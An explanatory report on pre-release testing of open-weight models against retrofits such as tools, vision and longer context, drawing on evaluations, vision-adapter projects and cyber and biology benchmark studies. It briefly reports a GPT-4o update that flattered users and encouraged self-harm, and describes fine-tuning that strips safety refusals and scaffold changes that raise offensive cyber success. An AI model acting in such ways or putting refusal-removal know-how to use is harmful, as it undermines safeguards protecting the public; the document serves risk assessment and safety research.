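# Should open-weight models be tested before release with the tools, vision and longer context that others may add?

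## What does it mean to test an open model as others may change it?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers it acquires in training, are available for anyone to download, run and alter. People can run the model even if the developer keeps the training data and code private. Before releasing a capable model, some developers run a dangerous capability assessment, which tests whether the model could substantially help cause severe harm, chiefly through biological or chemical weapons or cyberattacks. After release, other people can connect the model to tools such as a web browser, give it vision, train it further, or lengthen its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once, counted in word-pieces called tokens). Developers and researchers disagree about how many of these altered versions the assessment should cover.

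The shipped configuration is the model as released, with the inputs, context length and tools its developer supports. A retrofit is a capability that someone else adds later, and a retrofitted configuration is the released model plus one or more retrofits. Which capabilities count as retrofits depends on the model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two text-only open-weight models with a context window of 131,072 tokens. OpenAI trained them to use a browser and run Python code, so browsing is part of their shipped configuration, while vision would be a retrofit.

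Suppose a developer is about to release a text-only model. In one test, the model must identify the likely reasons a laboratory experiment went wrong. Many questions include a photograph, which the model can't process, so the testers drop those questions. On the rest, the model scores below the level the developer considers dangerous, so the developer publishes the weights. Months later, an outside group adds vision to the model. The modified model can read the photographs, but nobody has measured how it scores on the test.

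*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assessed gpt-oss-120b for OpenAI and used only the 101 questions of a virology test that needed no images, because the model cannot process images. Three weeks after gpt-oss was released, InternVL (2025), a project that builds vision-language models, published one whose language part starts from the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Autotrust has since added vision to the larger model too. The undated page for its *vision-gpt-oss-120b* reports 43.7% on MMMU, a general test of questions with images, and shows two downloads in the previous month. These models are good evidence that outsiders can add vision, but very weak evidence that the result is dangerous.

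### Why the last useful test comes before release

A hosted model runs on computers its developer controls, and customers reach it through a website or a programming interface. The developer decides which inputs the model accepts and which tools it can use, and can filter requests or close accounts. It can also undo a mistake. When outsiders found an April 2025 update of GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). OpenAI could not do this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. Halting downloads can still slow a model's spread, as the UK AI Security Institute notes in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, but it doesn't affect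 the copies people already have.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, recommends that developers re-test the affected parts of a model whenever its tools, agent capabilities or mode of release change materially. The developer of a hosted model can do this before customers get a new feature, and can drop the feature if the result is bad. When outsiders add something to an open-weight model, its developer may never learn of it. Even if the developer does learn of it and re-tests the model, it can no longer withhold the model or the addition.

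The difference between hosted and open models is not absolute. Tse and colleagues point out that customers can sometimes override a hosted model's safety training through the fine-tuning services that developers sell. An open release can also happen in stages. Z.AI let vetted security partners evaluate its GLM-5.3 first, widened access later, and published the weights last. This gives more time for tests, but publishing the weights still ends the developer's control.

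### What a low score establishes

Dangerous capability assessments mostly measure stand-ins for harm. In biology, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Testers can't observe that directly, so they ask the model to troubleshoot experiments or find errors in laboratory protocols. For cyberattacks, they have it attack practice networks. The virology test in the gpt-oss case comes from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk. Reflection, the developer of the open-weight model Beam, describes a version of this test in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Each question offers four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it selects all the correct ones and no others. Human experts got 21.1% of the text-only questions right. Reflection cautions that the test does not directly assess the ability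 to carry out laboratory work or how much a model would improve a real user's work.

Scores also depend on elicitation, which means testers' efforts to draw out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, extra computation or further training. The gpt-oss model card reports that, with the same weights, gpt-oss-120b scored 5.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general examination, at its lowest reasoning setting, 14.9% at its highest, and 19.0% at its highest with tools. Tools don't always help much, though. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, they raised the score at the highest setting only from 80.1% to 80.9%.

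A high score shows that a configuration can do the task in the test, but a low score shows only that the configuration did not do it with the elicitation used. Tse and colleagues likewise write that ordinary input-output tests of open models give only a lower bound on worst-case behaviour.

Dropping the image questions narrows the conclusion further. Reflection used 107 of the 279 questions in the current virology test and left out the 172 that need images. It warns that the result applies only to the text-only part. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) also used a text-only set, with 101 questions. For a separate test on DNA and protein sequences, it ran the model both with and without a Python tool. The same comparison for vision is possible only if someone first builds a version of the model that can process images.

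The hypothetical developer could try to guess how the model would do with vision added. A model that does well on written virology questions probably has knowledge that would help with the photographs, but it might misread them if the vision is added crudely. Both guesses are reasonable, and the text-only score doesn't show which is right.

### Removing refusals is different from adding ability

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and tests usually count a refusal as a wrong answer. The released gpt-oss scored zero on one set of long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them, so the score doesn't show what the model knows. To expose abilities that the weights already contain, Wallace and colleagues trained a version that almost never refused, with little or no loss of general ability. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, an opinion piece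 by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that outsiders released hundreds of such versions after gpt-oss came out.

A retrofit gives the system something it lacked. The text-only model in the example can't process a photograph, and removing its refusals wouldn't change that. Casper and colleagues describe a similar case involving text, in which O'Brien and others filtered a model's training data so that it learned very little about biological threats. The model could still answer questions on the subject effectively when the researchers gave it a relevant source, such as a textbook or a scientific paper. Removing such a model's refusals would expose little, because it has little of the knowledge, but a search tool could supply what is missing.

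The two kinds of change overlap in practice. Adding vision gives a model a new kind of input, which may also let it apply virology it already knew. Malicious fine-tuning is OpenAI's name for further training that a tester does to estimate the most harm an adversary could get from a model. It includes both removing refusals and training the model to be more skilled in a dangerous field. The distinction still matters for designing tests, because a developer who removes every refusal from a text-only model learns nothing about how it would handle the image questions.

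### Risk compared with what?

Test results still need to be judged against a standard. One candidate is marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and other tools already allow. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed a framework for analysing marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, and judged the research of the time insufficient to characterise it for open models.

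The choice of standard can decide whether a model is released. Beam scored 52% on the text-only virology questions, against the experts' 21.1%, so it would fail a standard that required a low score. It tied for third among 13 open models. Reflection rates Beam's effect on biological-weapons risk as "Limited", which in its framework means no material shift in the balance between attackers and defenders, and no material expansion of threats relative to comparable open models. A developer that judged Beam only by its absolute score on this test might well have rated the risk differently.

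Outsiders can add vision to older open models too, so the fair comparison is between the new model with vision and an older one with vision. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. They fine-tuned only their own model, and so underestimated the worst that rival open models could do. They also warn against relying on marginal risk alone, because open models could reach a dangerous level through a series of releases that are each only slightly more capable than the last.

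### Four policies for testing before release

Under the narrowest policy, the developer tests only the model it will release, with the inputs and tools it supports, and leaves later additions to the people who make them. In the example, the testers run the text questions, report the score and say that it covers only text. The report is accurate on the day of release, but it is still the only one available when someone adds vision to the model. Wallace and colleagues call studying only the released version the "key flaw" of earlier assessments, which often reported how readily a model refused unsafe prompts.

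A developer can also test the model with refusals removed. Outsiders make this change quickly and cheaply, and testing it keeps the developer from mistaking a trained refusal for a lack of knowledge. For the troubleshooting model, this test would include any text questions that the shipped version had declined to answer, but it would still leave out the image questions.

Under a broader policy, the developer also tests chosen retrofits by adding tools or vision to the model and assessing the combined system. The developer in the example would build a version that can see and run the questions with photographs. How much it learned would depend on whether it had thought to test vision and whether its retrofit was as good as the one outsiders later made. A poor retrofit could produce another falsely reassuring score. A developer also can't test every modification. Casper and colleagues call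 exhaustive testing of modifications computationally prohibitive, though they had in mind mainly the many ways of fine-tuning a model.

The remaining policy is to test the shipped configuration and leave a safety margin between the measured capability and the level judged unacceptable. If the developer sets the limit at 40% on the troubleshooting test (an invented figure), it might release a text-only model only if the model scores below 30%, leaving ten points for later gains and measurement error. This policy doesn't require predicting which retrofit will come, but someone must decide whether ten points is enough, and the shipped model's score isn't sufficient to determine that. Tse and colleagues argue for similarly stricter thresholds for open models, used alongside adversarial fine-tuning tests, so the policies can be combined.

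Most of the specialists quoted here want more than the first policy. The UK AI Security Institute calls worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning a crucial step for open releases, and Casper and colleagues call testing under modification necessary. As of March 2026, Casper's group knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests done before release. But a demand for fine-tuning tests doesn't settle whether to test with vision added. OpenAI holds that an assessment should cover a "reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model". When it tested gpt-oss, it removed refusals, trained the model further in biology and cybersecurity, and let it browse, but it kept the virology questions text-only. Developers have no common rule for deciding whether a reasonable range should include vision. Özcan and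 colleagues complain that the decision to release rests on each developer's judgment, and that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable evaluations.

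## How are tools, vision and longer context added after release?

Whether a developer should test a text-only model with vision depends partly on how hard it is for outsiders to add vision. In 2026 it isn't very hard. Several people and small companies have done it with roughly 100,000 image examples, and one report puts the cost at about $2,000. Connecting a model to tools often takes no training, and lengthening its context window takes little or none.

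### Connecting a model to tools

A language model produces only text, so it needs software around it, called a scaffold, to open web pages or run programs. The scaffold adds a list of the available tools to the prompt, with the format for requesting each one. To search the web, the model writes a request in that format, giving the tool's name and the search terms. A parser extracts the request from the model's text, and the scaffold runs the search and adds the results to the prompt. The model then writes either another request or its final answer.

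Connecting a model to tools doesn't change its weights. If the developer trained the model to call tools, much of the necessary software already exists. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Flash Vision Exp* explains how to run one of DeepSeek's models with vLLM, an open-source program for serving models. Tool calls are turned on with two settings, one that names the parser for reading the calls in the model's output and one that lets the model choose when to call a tool. Someone still has to connect the tools, but that is ordinary programming and probably takes hours or days.

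A model needs further training when it can't write usable tool requests. Some models ignore the format or get it wrong, and examples in the prompt don't always fix that. A tool may also require an ability that the model lacks, such as finding the right place to click on a screen. 0xSero, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, tried to add this ability to GLM-5.2, a text-only model from Z.AI. 0xSero trained an add-on, *fable-glm-vision*, on 30,800 examples that each pair a screenshot and an instruction with the correct place to click.

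0xSero tested a further-trained version, *GLM-Local-Vision Checkpoint (Mixed Dataset Step 1000)* (2026), on 50 screenshots. The model wrote a well-formed click command for 46 of them, but the clicks landed an average of 564 units from the target on a 999-by-999 grid. Two random points on that grid are about 521 units apart on average, so by this measure the clicks were no better than guesses.

Tools can also stand in for vision. A scaffold can send an image to a separate vision model and give the text-only model a written description of it. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) lists several systems that already coordinated models in roughly this way, including Visual ChatGPT. This needs no training, so people can set it up on the day a model comes out. But any detail the description leaves out is lost, which is one reason to connect images to the model directly.

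### How a projector connects images to a language model

Direct vision starts with an image encoder, a network that divides a picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A language model also works on lists of numbers, one for each token. The encoder's lists differ in length and meaning, so a small network called a projector converts them into lists the language model can use.

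Researchers had joined image encoders to language models in similar ways since at least 2021. Liu and colleagues' version, LLaVA, is the origin of the simple design that most outside retrofits now follow. They took a published encoder, CLIP, and an open language model, Vicuna. Their projector was a single grid of adjustable numbers, W. If Z is the encoder's output, the projector computes

H = W × Z

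where H is a sequence of lists, each the same length as the list for a word token. The language model then processes H together with the tokens of the user's question.

Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. They first trained only the projector, using 595,000 pairs of images and captions. This took less than four hours on eight A100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip. They then trained both the projector and the language model on 158,000 examples of questions, descriptions and reasoning about images, which took less than ten hours on the same chips. Together, the two stages took less than 14 hours on eight chips, or 112 chip-hours.

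The data also took little human work to make. The team gave a text-only version of GPT-4 the captions of existing images and the positions of objects in them, and had it write the questions and answers. People wrote only a few examples to show the format.

The second stage changed the language model's own weights. Later projects kept the overall design but varied the parts. For instance, *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) merges neighbouring patches in groups of four and uses a two-layer projector.

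### Vision for much larger models

Z.AI published GLM-5.2's weights on 16 June 2026 (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). The model has about 750 billion parameters, so retraining all of it on images would be expensive. Baseten, a company that hosts AI models for customers, describes in *GLM 5.2 With Vision* how it added vision without retraining the whole model. It took the image encoder from Kimi K2.6, an open model by Moonshot AI, and trained only a projector with 50 million parameters, leaving the encoder and the language model unchanged.

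Baseten trained the projector on 66,000 public images with short questions and answers, going through them twice in batches of 64. The model improved slowly for most of the first pass, then its error fell sharply after about 900 steps. Baseten thinks this is when the projector had learned to match image features to GLM's internal representations.

The training answers contained no reasoning, and as a side effect, GLM almost never reasoned before answering a question about an image. Baseten fixed this by again changing only the projector, using reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and the training favours those that earn a reward.

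*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (Lee, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) is a later and fuller account from Baseten's research group. For reinforcement learning, the group turned 16,384 mathematics problems into images, so that the model had to read the image to solve each one. They trained GLM-5.2's projector for 154 rounds, each with 64 problems and eight attempts per problem, for a total of about 79,000 attempts.

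The two accounts differ on the earlier training. Baseten first started the projector from random numbers. Lee and colleagues used 131,072 conversations about images and adapted Kimi's existing projector by fitting a mathematical map between the two models' representations of the same tokens, which takes minutes on one chip. Baseten's first version scored 55% on MMMU-Pro, a hard exam with images, and the later one scored 56.8%, so the extra data and the head start don't seem to have mattered much for that score. The later version scored only 42.3% without the images, which shows that the images did matter.

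Lee and colleagues repeated the method on GLM-5.3 and on Nemotron-3-Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters. They also trained the GLM-5.2 projector further on individual visual skills, using only 1,000 examples for each. Accuracy at matching points between pictures rose from 26.2% to 56.4%, but counting improved by only 5.8 percentage points. Improving one visual skill may therefore take very little extra data, depending on the skill.

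### What the work costs and who can do it

Training even a small projector requires hardware that can hold the whole language model. The model's weights never change, but the error signal has to travel back through them to reach the projector.

0xSero got around this by shrinking GLM-5.2. The model is divided into specialised blocks called experts, and 0xSero kept only 32 of every 256 and stored the rest of the model at low numerical precision. The smaller model fitted on four H100s, a newer Nvidia chip. Each training step took about 57 seconds, so the 1,750 steps completed by 19 July would take about 28 hours, or 111 chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, that comes to roughly $330. But the run was unfinished and hadn't yet reached the sharp fall in error that Baseten saw.

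A more complete project added vision to DeepSeek V4 Flash, a text-only model with 284 billion parameters. WebBrain, which builds AI agents that operate web browsers, trained a projector of 40 million parameters on 100,000 examples, and a480 published the result for WebBrain in *DeepSeek V4 Flash Vision NVFP4*. According to Daily News' short news summary, *Giving DeepSeek V4 Flash Vision via a 40M-Parameter Connector*, a project with the same specifications cost around $2,000. The summary gives no breakdown, so the figure is reliable only as an order of magnitude.

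Besides the cost, WebBrain had to solve two technical problems. DeepSeek's model uses the identity of each text token to decide which experts process it. Image patches have no such identity, so WebBrain had to invent a rule for assigning them to experts. The compressed version of the model also couldn't carry the error signal backwards, so WebBrain rebuilt an uncompressed one for training. This work requires someone who understands how large models work inside, but not a large laboratory.

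Using a finished retrofit is much easier. Baseten's *GLM-5.2-Vision (FP8)* offers the complete system for download, with the extra software it needs, and runs on eight high-end data-centre chips. Hartford's *GLM-5.2-Vision-GGUF* repackages it for llama.cpp, a program that runs models on many kinds of hardware. This version puts the encoder and projector in one separate file, so anyone already running a compatible compressed version of GLM-5.2 can add vision by downloading that file.

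In *GLM 5.2 with vision!*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, CosmicRaisins reported getting Baseten's version to run on four DGX Sparks, which are small desktop machines. Another user had run it in opencode, a program that lets a model work on code, so the system had both vision and tools. That user said it behaved correctly.

### Lengthening the context window

A language model processes the tokens of a passage together, so it needs a way to represent their order. Most current models use rotary position embedding, or RoPE, which rotates parts of each token's numbers by angles that grow with the token's position. A model trained on passages of 2,048 tokens was not trained on the angles for position 30,000. If someone gives it a longer passage without adapting it first, it may give some tokens far too much weight, and its output breaks down.

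Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, got around this by squeezing the positions into the range the model already knew. They replaced each position m with

m′ = m × L / L′

where L is the original context window and L′ is the longer one. To go from 2,048 tokens to 32,768, the formula divides every position by 16. Position 32,000 becomes 2,000, which the model has seen in training.

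Neighbouring tokens now sit only a sixteenth of a position apart, so the model needs some training to adjust. Chen and colleagues needed no more than 1,000 training steps for versions of Meta's LLaMA with 7 to 65 billion parameters. *YaRN* (2023), which introduced a more efficient method, puts the text needed for Chen and colleagues' method at a few billion tokens, far less than developers use to train a model originally.

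Position interpolation divides every position by the same number, which slows all of RoPE's rotations equally. RoPE's fast rotations help the model tell neighbouring tokens apart, while its slow ones track distances across a long passage. *Thus Spake Long-Context Large Language Model* (2025) criticises position interpolation for neglecting such differences. NTK interpolation instead changes the speeds unevenly by altering the base number that RoPE computes them from, as *PoSE* (2023) explains.

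YaRN leaves the fastest rotations unchanged, fully rescales the slowest, and partly rescales those in between. It also adjusts how sharply attention focuses on particular tokens. *YaRN* reports needing a tenth of the training tokens that earlier methods needed, and 2.5 times fewer steps. That would be about 400 steps, compared with Chen and colleagues' 1,000.

Small extensions to the context window can work without further training. According to *The What, Why, and How of Context Length Extension Techniques* (2024), a version of YaRN that adjusts the scaling as the text grows can more than double the window this way. The person making the change edits the software's settings but not the weights.

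Developers use these methods themselves. DeepSeek trained V4.1 Flash with a window of 65,536 tokens and used YaRN to extend it 16-fold to 1,048,576, according to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*. GLM-5.2 also came with a window of a million tokens. Outsiders have little reason to extend a window that long, which may be why examples of outside extensions dated 2025 or 2026 are hard to find. Even the LLaMA extension came from Chen and colleagues at Meta, who published their method about four months after the company released the model.

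### How soon outsiders added vision

Better dates are available for vision, and InternVL's three-week turnaround on gpt-oss-20b wasn't exceptional. At least two separate projects added vision to GLM-5.2 within 36 days. The other, *GLM-5.2-VL (vLLM edition)*, uses Gemma 4's image encoder and about 400 lines of extra code. Its makers also had to work around GLM's prompt template, which replaces images with a statement that the model can't see them.

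umans-ai did similar work with DeepSeek's smaller model, V4 Flash. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* dates the model's preview to April 2026 and describes the later 0731 version as further training on an unchanged architecture. Willison (2026) noted the 0731 version on 31 July in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731*. By 12 August, umans-ai had added vision to it in *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731-Vision*, using a cross-attention adapter, which feeds image information into the language model's inner layers instead of adding it to the input.

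Most of the makers didn't date their work, so the delays below are upper limits, based on the latest date each retrofit could have appeared.

| Model | Released | Vision added by | Appeared by | Longest possible delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | Baseten | 19 July | 33 days |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | Makers of *GLM-5.2-VL (vLLM edition)* | 22 July | 36 days |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash preview | April 2026 | WebBrain | 7 August | about 4 months |
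| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 31 July 2026 | WebBrain | 7 August | 7 days |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 31 July 2026 | umans-ai | 12 August | 12 days |

The date for Baseten comes from 0xSero, who credited Baseten's method in the 19 July version. WebBrain's two entries show how much the delay depends on earlier work. Its first retrofit may have taken up to four months to appear, but by 7 August a480 was also offering a package for the week-old 0731 version. By then WebBrain already had its encoder, training method and serving software. It also credits Baseten for the overall construction. Baseten can't have had a working version before GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June, so WebBrain followed Baseten by at most 52 days.

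These are the dates of first versions, some of which were rough. umans-ai offers its model as a starting point for further training, and WebBrain calls its own experimental. The sample also leans towards quick cases. GLM-5.2 and V4 Flash were popular, capable models that lacked vision, so people had an obvious reason to add it. A less popular model might get a retrofit much later, or never.

| Retrofit | Cost | Skill | Delay after release | Do the weights change? |
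| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tools | Mostly programming time, plus training if the model can't write usable requests | Ordinary programming for a model already trained to use tools | Can be immediate | No, unless the model needs training |
| Vision | At most 112 chip-hours for LLaVA; reportedly about $2,000 for a DeepSeek V4 Flash retrofit | Machine-learning engineering to build; much less to install a finished one | From at most a week to at most about four months in the 2026 cases | Not in the GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek cases; yes in LLaVA's second stage |
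| Longer context | No training for a small extension; up to 1,000 steps for a 16-fold one | Editing settings, or some experience of training models | About four months for LLaMA, by its own developer; immediate where settings are enough | Only if someone trains the model further |

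## How much do such additions raise dangerous capabilities?

Tools can raise scores a lot on tasks that need calculation or many steps, but hardly at all on others. There is much less evidence on vision, and almost none on longer context. The most useful studies test the same weights with and without the addition, because two different models also differ in many other ways. Such studies are uncommon. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) notes that researchers rarely separate the scaffold's contribution to an agent's gains from the model's. Many of the studies that do separate them use harmless tasks such as customer service, so they are only a rough guide to the effect on biological or cyber risk.

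### An early attempt to put the gains on one scale

Ten extra percentage points on a mathematics test and ten on a virology test may reflect very different amounts of progress. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose developers train a model with an amount of computation C, and someone then adds a tool that raises its score. Let C′ be the computation needed to train a model that reaches the higher score without the tool. Then

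compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

A gain of 5 means that the tool improved the score as much as five times the training computation would have.

One example in Davidson and colleagues' survey is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computation to train, so using tools helped Toolformer more than a 20-fold increase in training computation would have. Most of the techniques in the survey were equivalent to increasing training computation more than 5-fold, and some more than 20-fold. The highest figure in the survey's main summary was above 3,900-fold, for training a model to follow instructions. The extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

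Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and they had little confidence in any single estimate. Some of their extrapolations, which went as high as 1.2 million times the training computation, seemed implausible to them. Each gain also applies only to the test used to measure it. A calculator may improve a model's arithmetic as much as 20 times the training computation would, without improving its answers about viruses.

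The survey also covers only models from 2023 and earlier, many of which had no training in tool use. Developers now often train models to use tools before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, so connecting such a model to a browser may add less than the older figures suggest. Later studies mostly report gains in percentage points, so it is hard to tell whether gains on Davidson's scale have grown or shrunk. That scale may still be useful for deciding how large a safety margin should be.

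### Tools in biology tests

The clearest comparison in biology comes from the US and UK AI safety institutes, which jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The US institute used questions from LAB-Bench, a multiple-choice benchmark of practical biological research. It ran Sonnet and three other models on two of the question sets twice, once with a Python interpreter and software for handling DNA and protein sequences, and once without these tools. Staff also read the logs of trial runs and adjusted the tools to prevent common errors.

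On 600 questions about sequences, the tools raised Sonnet's score from well below that of human experts to slightly above it. They also significantly improved that of OpenAI's o1-preview. The tools probably helped because the questions require exact operations on long strings of letters, which a short program does much more reliably than a language model.

On 33 questions about cloning DNA, the tools made no clear difference, although the institute had expected them to help there too. With so few questions, the test could easily have missed a moderate gain. A model that gets half the answers right has a standard error of about nine percentage points on 33 questions, compared with two on 600.

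Claude is a hosted model, but the comparison is relevant to open models because only the tools changed. US AISI's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide for developers, cites the joint tests when it suggests giving models the tools that human experts use. US AISI and UK AISI point out that a model may also do worse with a tool if it makes a mistake using it.

Scores on written questions may be a poor guide to how well a model will do with tools. Reflection ran its biology knowledge tests without tools, even though it had trained Beam to use them. Beam came first among 13 open models on a test of laboratory work with human pathogens, with 61%. On a DNA-design task that required Python and a command line, it came eleventh, passing 82% of its completed attempts while three other models passed all of theirs. A developer couldn't have predicted that ranking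 from the written tests, but the ranking is shaky because the task had only ten targets and Beam solved each at least once in three tries.

### Scaffolds and spending in cyber tests

Cyber tests usually give the model a command line from the start, so researchers have looked at what else an attacker could change. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) studied this with an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, and a budget of eight H100 chip-hours, worth less than $36. It used capture-the-flag challenges, in which an agent finds a hidden piece of text by breaking into a practice system or decoding a file.

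The model started at 58% on 36 challenges from a contest for high-school students. Wei and colleagues improved this by more than 40% in relative terms, which would put it above 81%. They tried five changes:

- giving the model several attempts at each challenge
- allowing more steps in each attempt
- having the model rewrite its instructions after a failure
- training the model on 33 of its own successful attempts
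- having the model redesign its scaffold

Rewriting the instructions gave the largest gain for the money. More attempts and more steps also helped, but each increase helped less than the one before.

The 40% figure needs care because the starting score is for a single attempt, while the best results count a challenge as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. Counting several attempts is fair when an attacker can practise on a copy of the target and tell at once whether the attack has worked, but it overstates the danger to a system that locks the attacker out after a few failures. On the other hand, Wei and colleagues allowed no outside help and didn't add a web browser, so a real attacker could do more than they did.

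Spending more on each attempt can also raise the score without any change to the model or its tools. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, one of the models to which outsiders have added vision, three times on each of 39 harder capture-the-flag challenges. The model solved 76.1% counting only successes that cost up to $0.80, and 86.4% with the full limit of $2.10, a difference of about four challenges. At the lower limit, it nearly matched the 76.2% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reached at the higher one.

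Extra spending helped much less with defensive work. When Kassianik and colleagues doubled the same model's spending limit from $2.10 to $4.20 on a set of incident investigations, its score rose only from 73.0% to 73.9%. They suggest that success depends more on choosing the right searches than on reasoning for longer.

Removing tools sometimes has surprisingly little effect. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), researchers removed the Python, command-line and text-editing tools from two models' scaffolds in cyber tests. Scores fell only slightly because the models generally found simple workarounds, though they used more tokens without Python or the command line. Python was still available on the test computer, so the study mainly shows that these tools can substitute for each other. It doesn't show what a model could do without any of them.

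### How much can the scaffold alone change?

Tests on harmless tasks show that the choice of scaffold can matter as much as the choice of model. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran several models on general assistant tasks and found that changing the scaffold moved a single model's score by as much as 28 percentage points. The most capable Anthropic model gained the most from structured scaffolds on the harder tasks, although Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds. Developers therefore can't assume that scaffolds will matter less as models improve.

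Some reported effects are less certain. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing one scaffold setting raised GPT-4o's score on customer-service tasks from 0.400 to 0.667. But the test used only 15 tasks, and run-to-run noise was about half as large as the effect.

Gains from better scaffolds may also flatten as the scaffolds become more complex. *Harness Engineering* (2026) presents this as a hypothesis that still needs testing, and cites a deliberately minimal scaffold that solves about 74% of a well-known set of programming tasks. It also cites a study by Lin and others in which tools added 3.3 percentage points and long-term memory added 5.6, while changing the system prompt alone lowered the score by 2.3. If the hypothesis is right, a developer could get most of the gain with a fairly simple scaffold.

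*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that a new scaffold can change which tasks a model solves without raising its overall score. Average scores can therefore hide an increase in dangerous capabilities, since a scaffold that makes one critical step possible may be worrying even if the model does worse on other tasks.

### Vision

The best test of a vision retrofit would be to add vision to a text-only model and run it on dangerous capability questions with and without the pictures. No one seems to have published such a result. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, the source of the virology scores for gpt-oss and Beam, would be a natural choice. It covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting, and excludes explicitly hazardous material. The experts' score of 21.1% is for the text-only questions, so it isn't a baseline for the 62% of questions that need images.

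GLM-5.2 would be a good model to start with because it had the highest text-only score of the 13 models that Reflection compared, and at least two groups have already given it vision. It scored 56.4%, or about 60 correct answers out of 107. If, hypothetically, it also got a third of the 172 image questions right with vision, it would have about 117 correct answers out of 279, or 42%. The percentage would fall even though the model could answer 57 more questions, so a fair comparison has to use the same questions each time.

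The experiment would also need a version with the images withheld, because models can sometimes guess the answer from the text. When Lee and colleagues tested their GLM-5.2 retrofit on a general exam, withholding the images lowered its score by 14.5 percentage points, so a cheap retrofit can make real use of images. This is weak evidence about virology, because reading a diagram in an exam may be much easier than working out from a photograph why a cell culture failed.

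Some biology questions outside virology also use images. LAB-Bench has 181 questions about images of figures from research papers and 244 about images of tables. When US AISI and UK AISI jointly tested Sonnet in 2024, it did about as well as human experts on the tables but significantly worse on the figures. Sonnet had built-in vision, so having vision didn't guarantee expert performance. But the result is two years old, and the institutes didn't measure how much the images contributed to the scores.

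For a model like GLM-5.2, the image questions may not change the main conclusion much, since the model already beats the experts on text. They could matter more for a model that scores just below a developer's limit. The US draft guide notes that image analysis could also let a model give practical help, by interpreting experimental results and spotting problems with how someone has set up equipment.

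### Longer context

Published tests of dangerous capabilities rarely vary the context window while keeping everything else fixed. Most of the evidence concerns token budgets, which limit how much a model can process or write over a whole task, not how much it can take in at once. A model can have a large budget and a small window, or the reverse.

The best illustration is *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), which describes agents that build and run simulations of electrical circuits. In one successful run, the agent made 153 requests to the model, and the text included with each request grew to 164,000 tokens. A model with gpt-oss's window of 131,072 tokens couldn't have held all of that at once. Limits on output tokens also caused failures. With a limit of 115,000, one model passed only 1 of 48 construction runs because the agent reached the limit before writing anything.

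Cyber tests give similar hints. When Wei and colleagues let their model take more steps, they noticed that the context window could become a limit, especially if the scaffold couldn't shorten the history. Kassianik and colleagues had their software condense the history whenever it reached 90% of the window. This lets a model continue a long task in a small window, but it may lose some details. To find out what a longer window adds, researchers would have to compare it with a short window plus condensing, which any outsider can already use.

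Developers may not test even the full context window they ship. Beam accepts a million tokens, but Reflection ran its biology tests with a window of 256,000. Most of the questions were probably short enough that this made no difference. The smaller window could matter for a task that requires working through a large collection of scientific papers.

### Why additions interact

People can combine retrofits, and the combined effect may be larger or smaller than the sum of the separate ones. Suppose a task has two steps. The model must read a photograph and then analyse what it shows, and it succeeds only if it gets both right. If the steps are independent, then

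chance of success = chance of reading correctly × chance of analysing correctly

In an invented example, a model must succeed at two independent steps to complete a task. Vision raises its chance of success at the first step from 0.1 to 0.8, and tools raise its chance at the second from 0.3 to 0.6. The original model completes the task 3% of the time. Tools alone raise this to 6% and vision alone to 24%, but the two together raise it to 48%. A developer who added only tools would conclude that they hardly mattered. Developers could make the same mistake whenever a task needs several abilities and the model lacks more than one.

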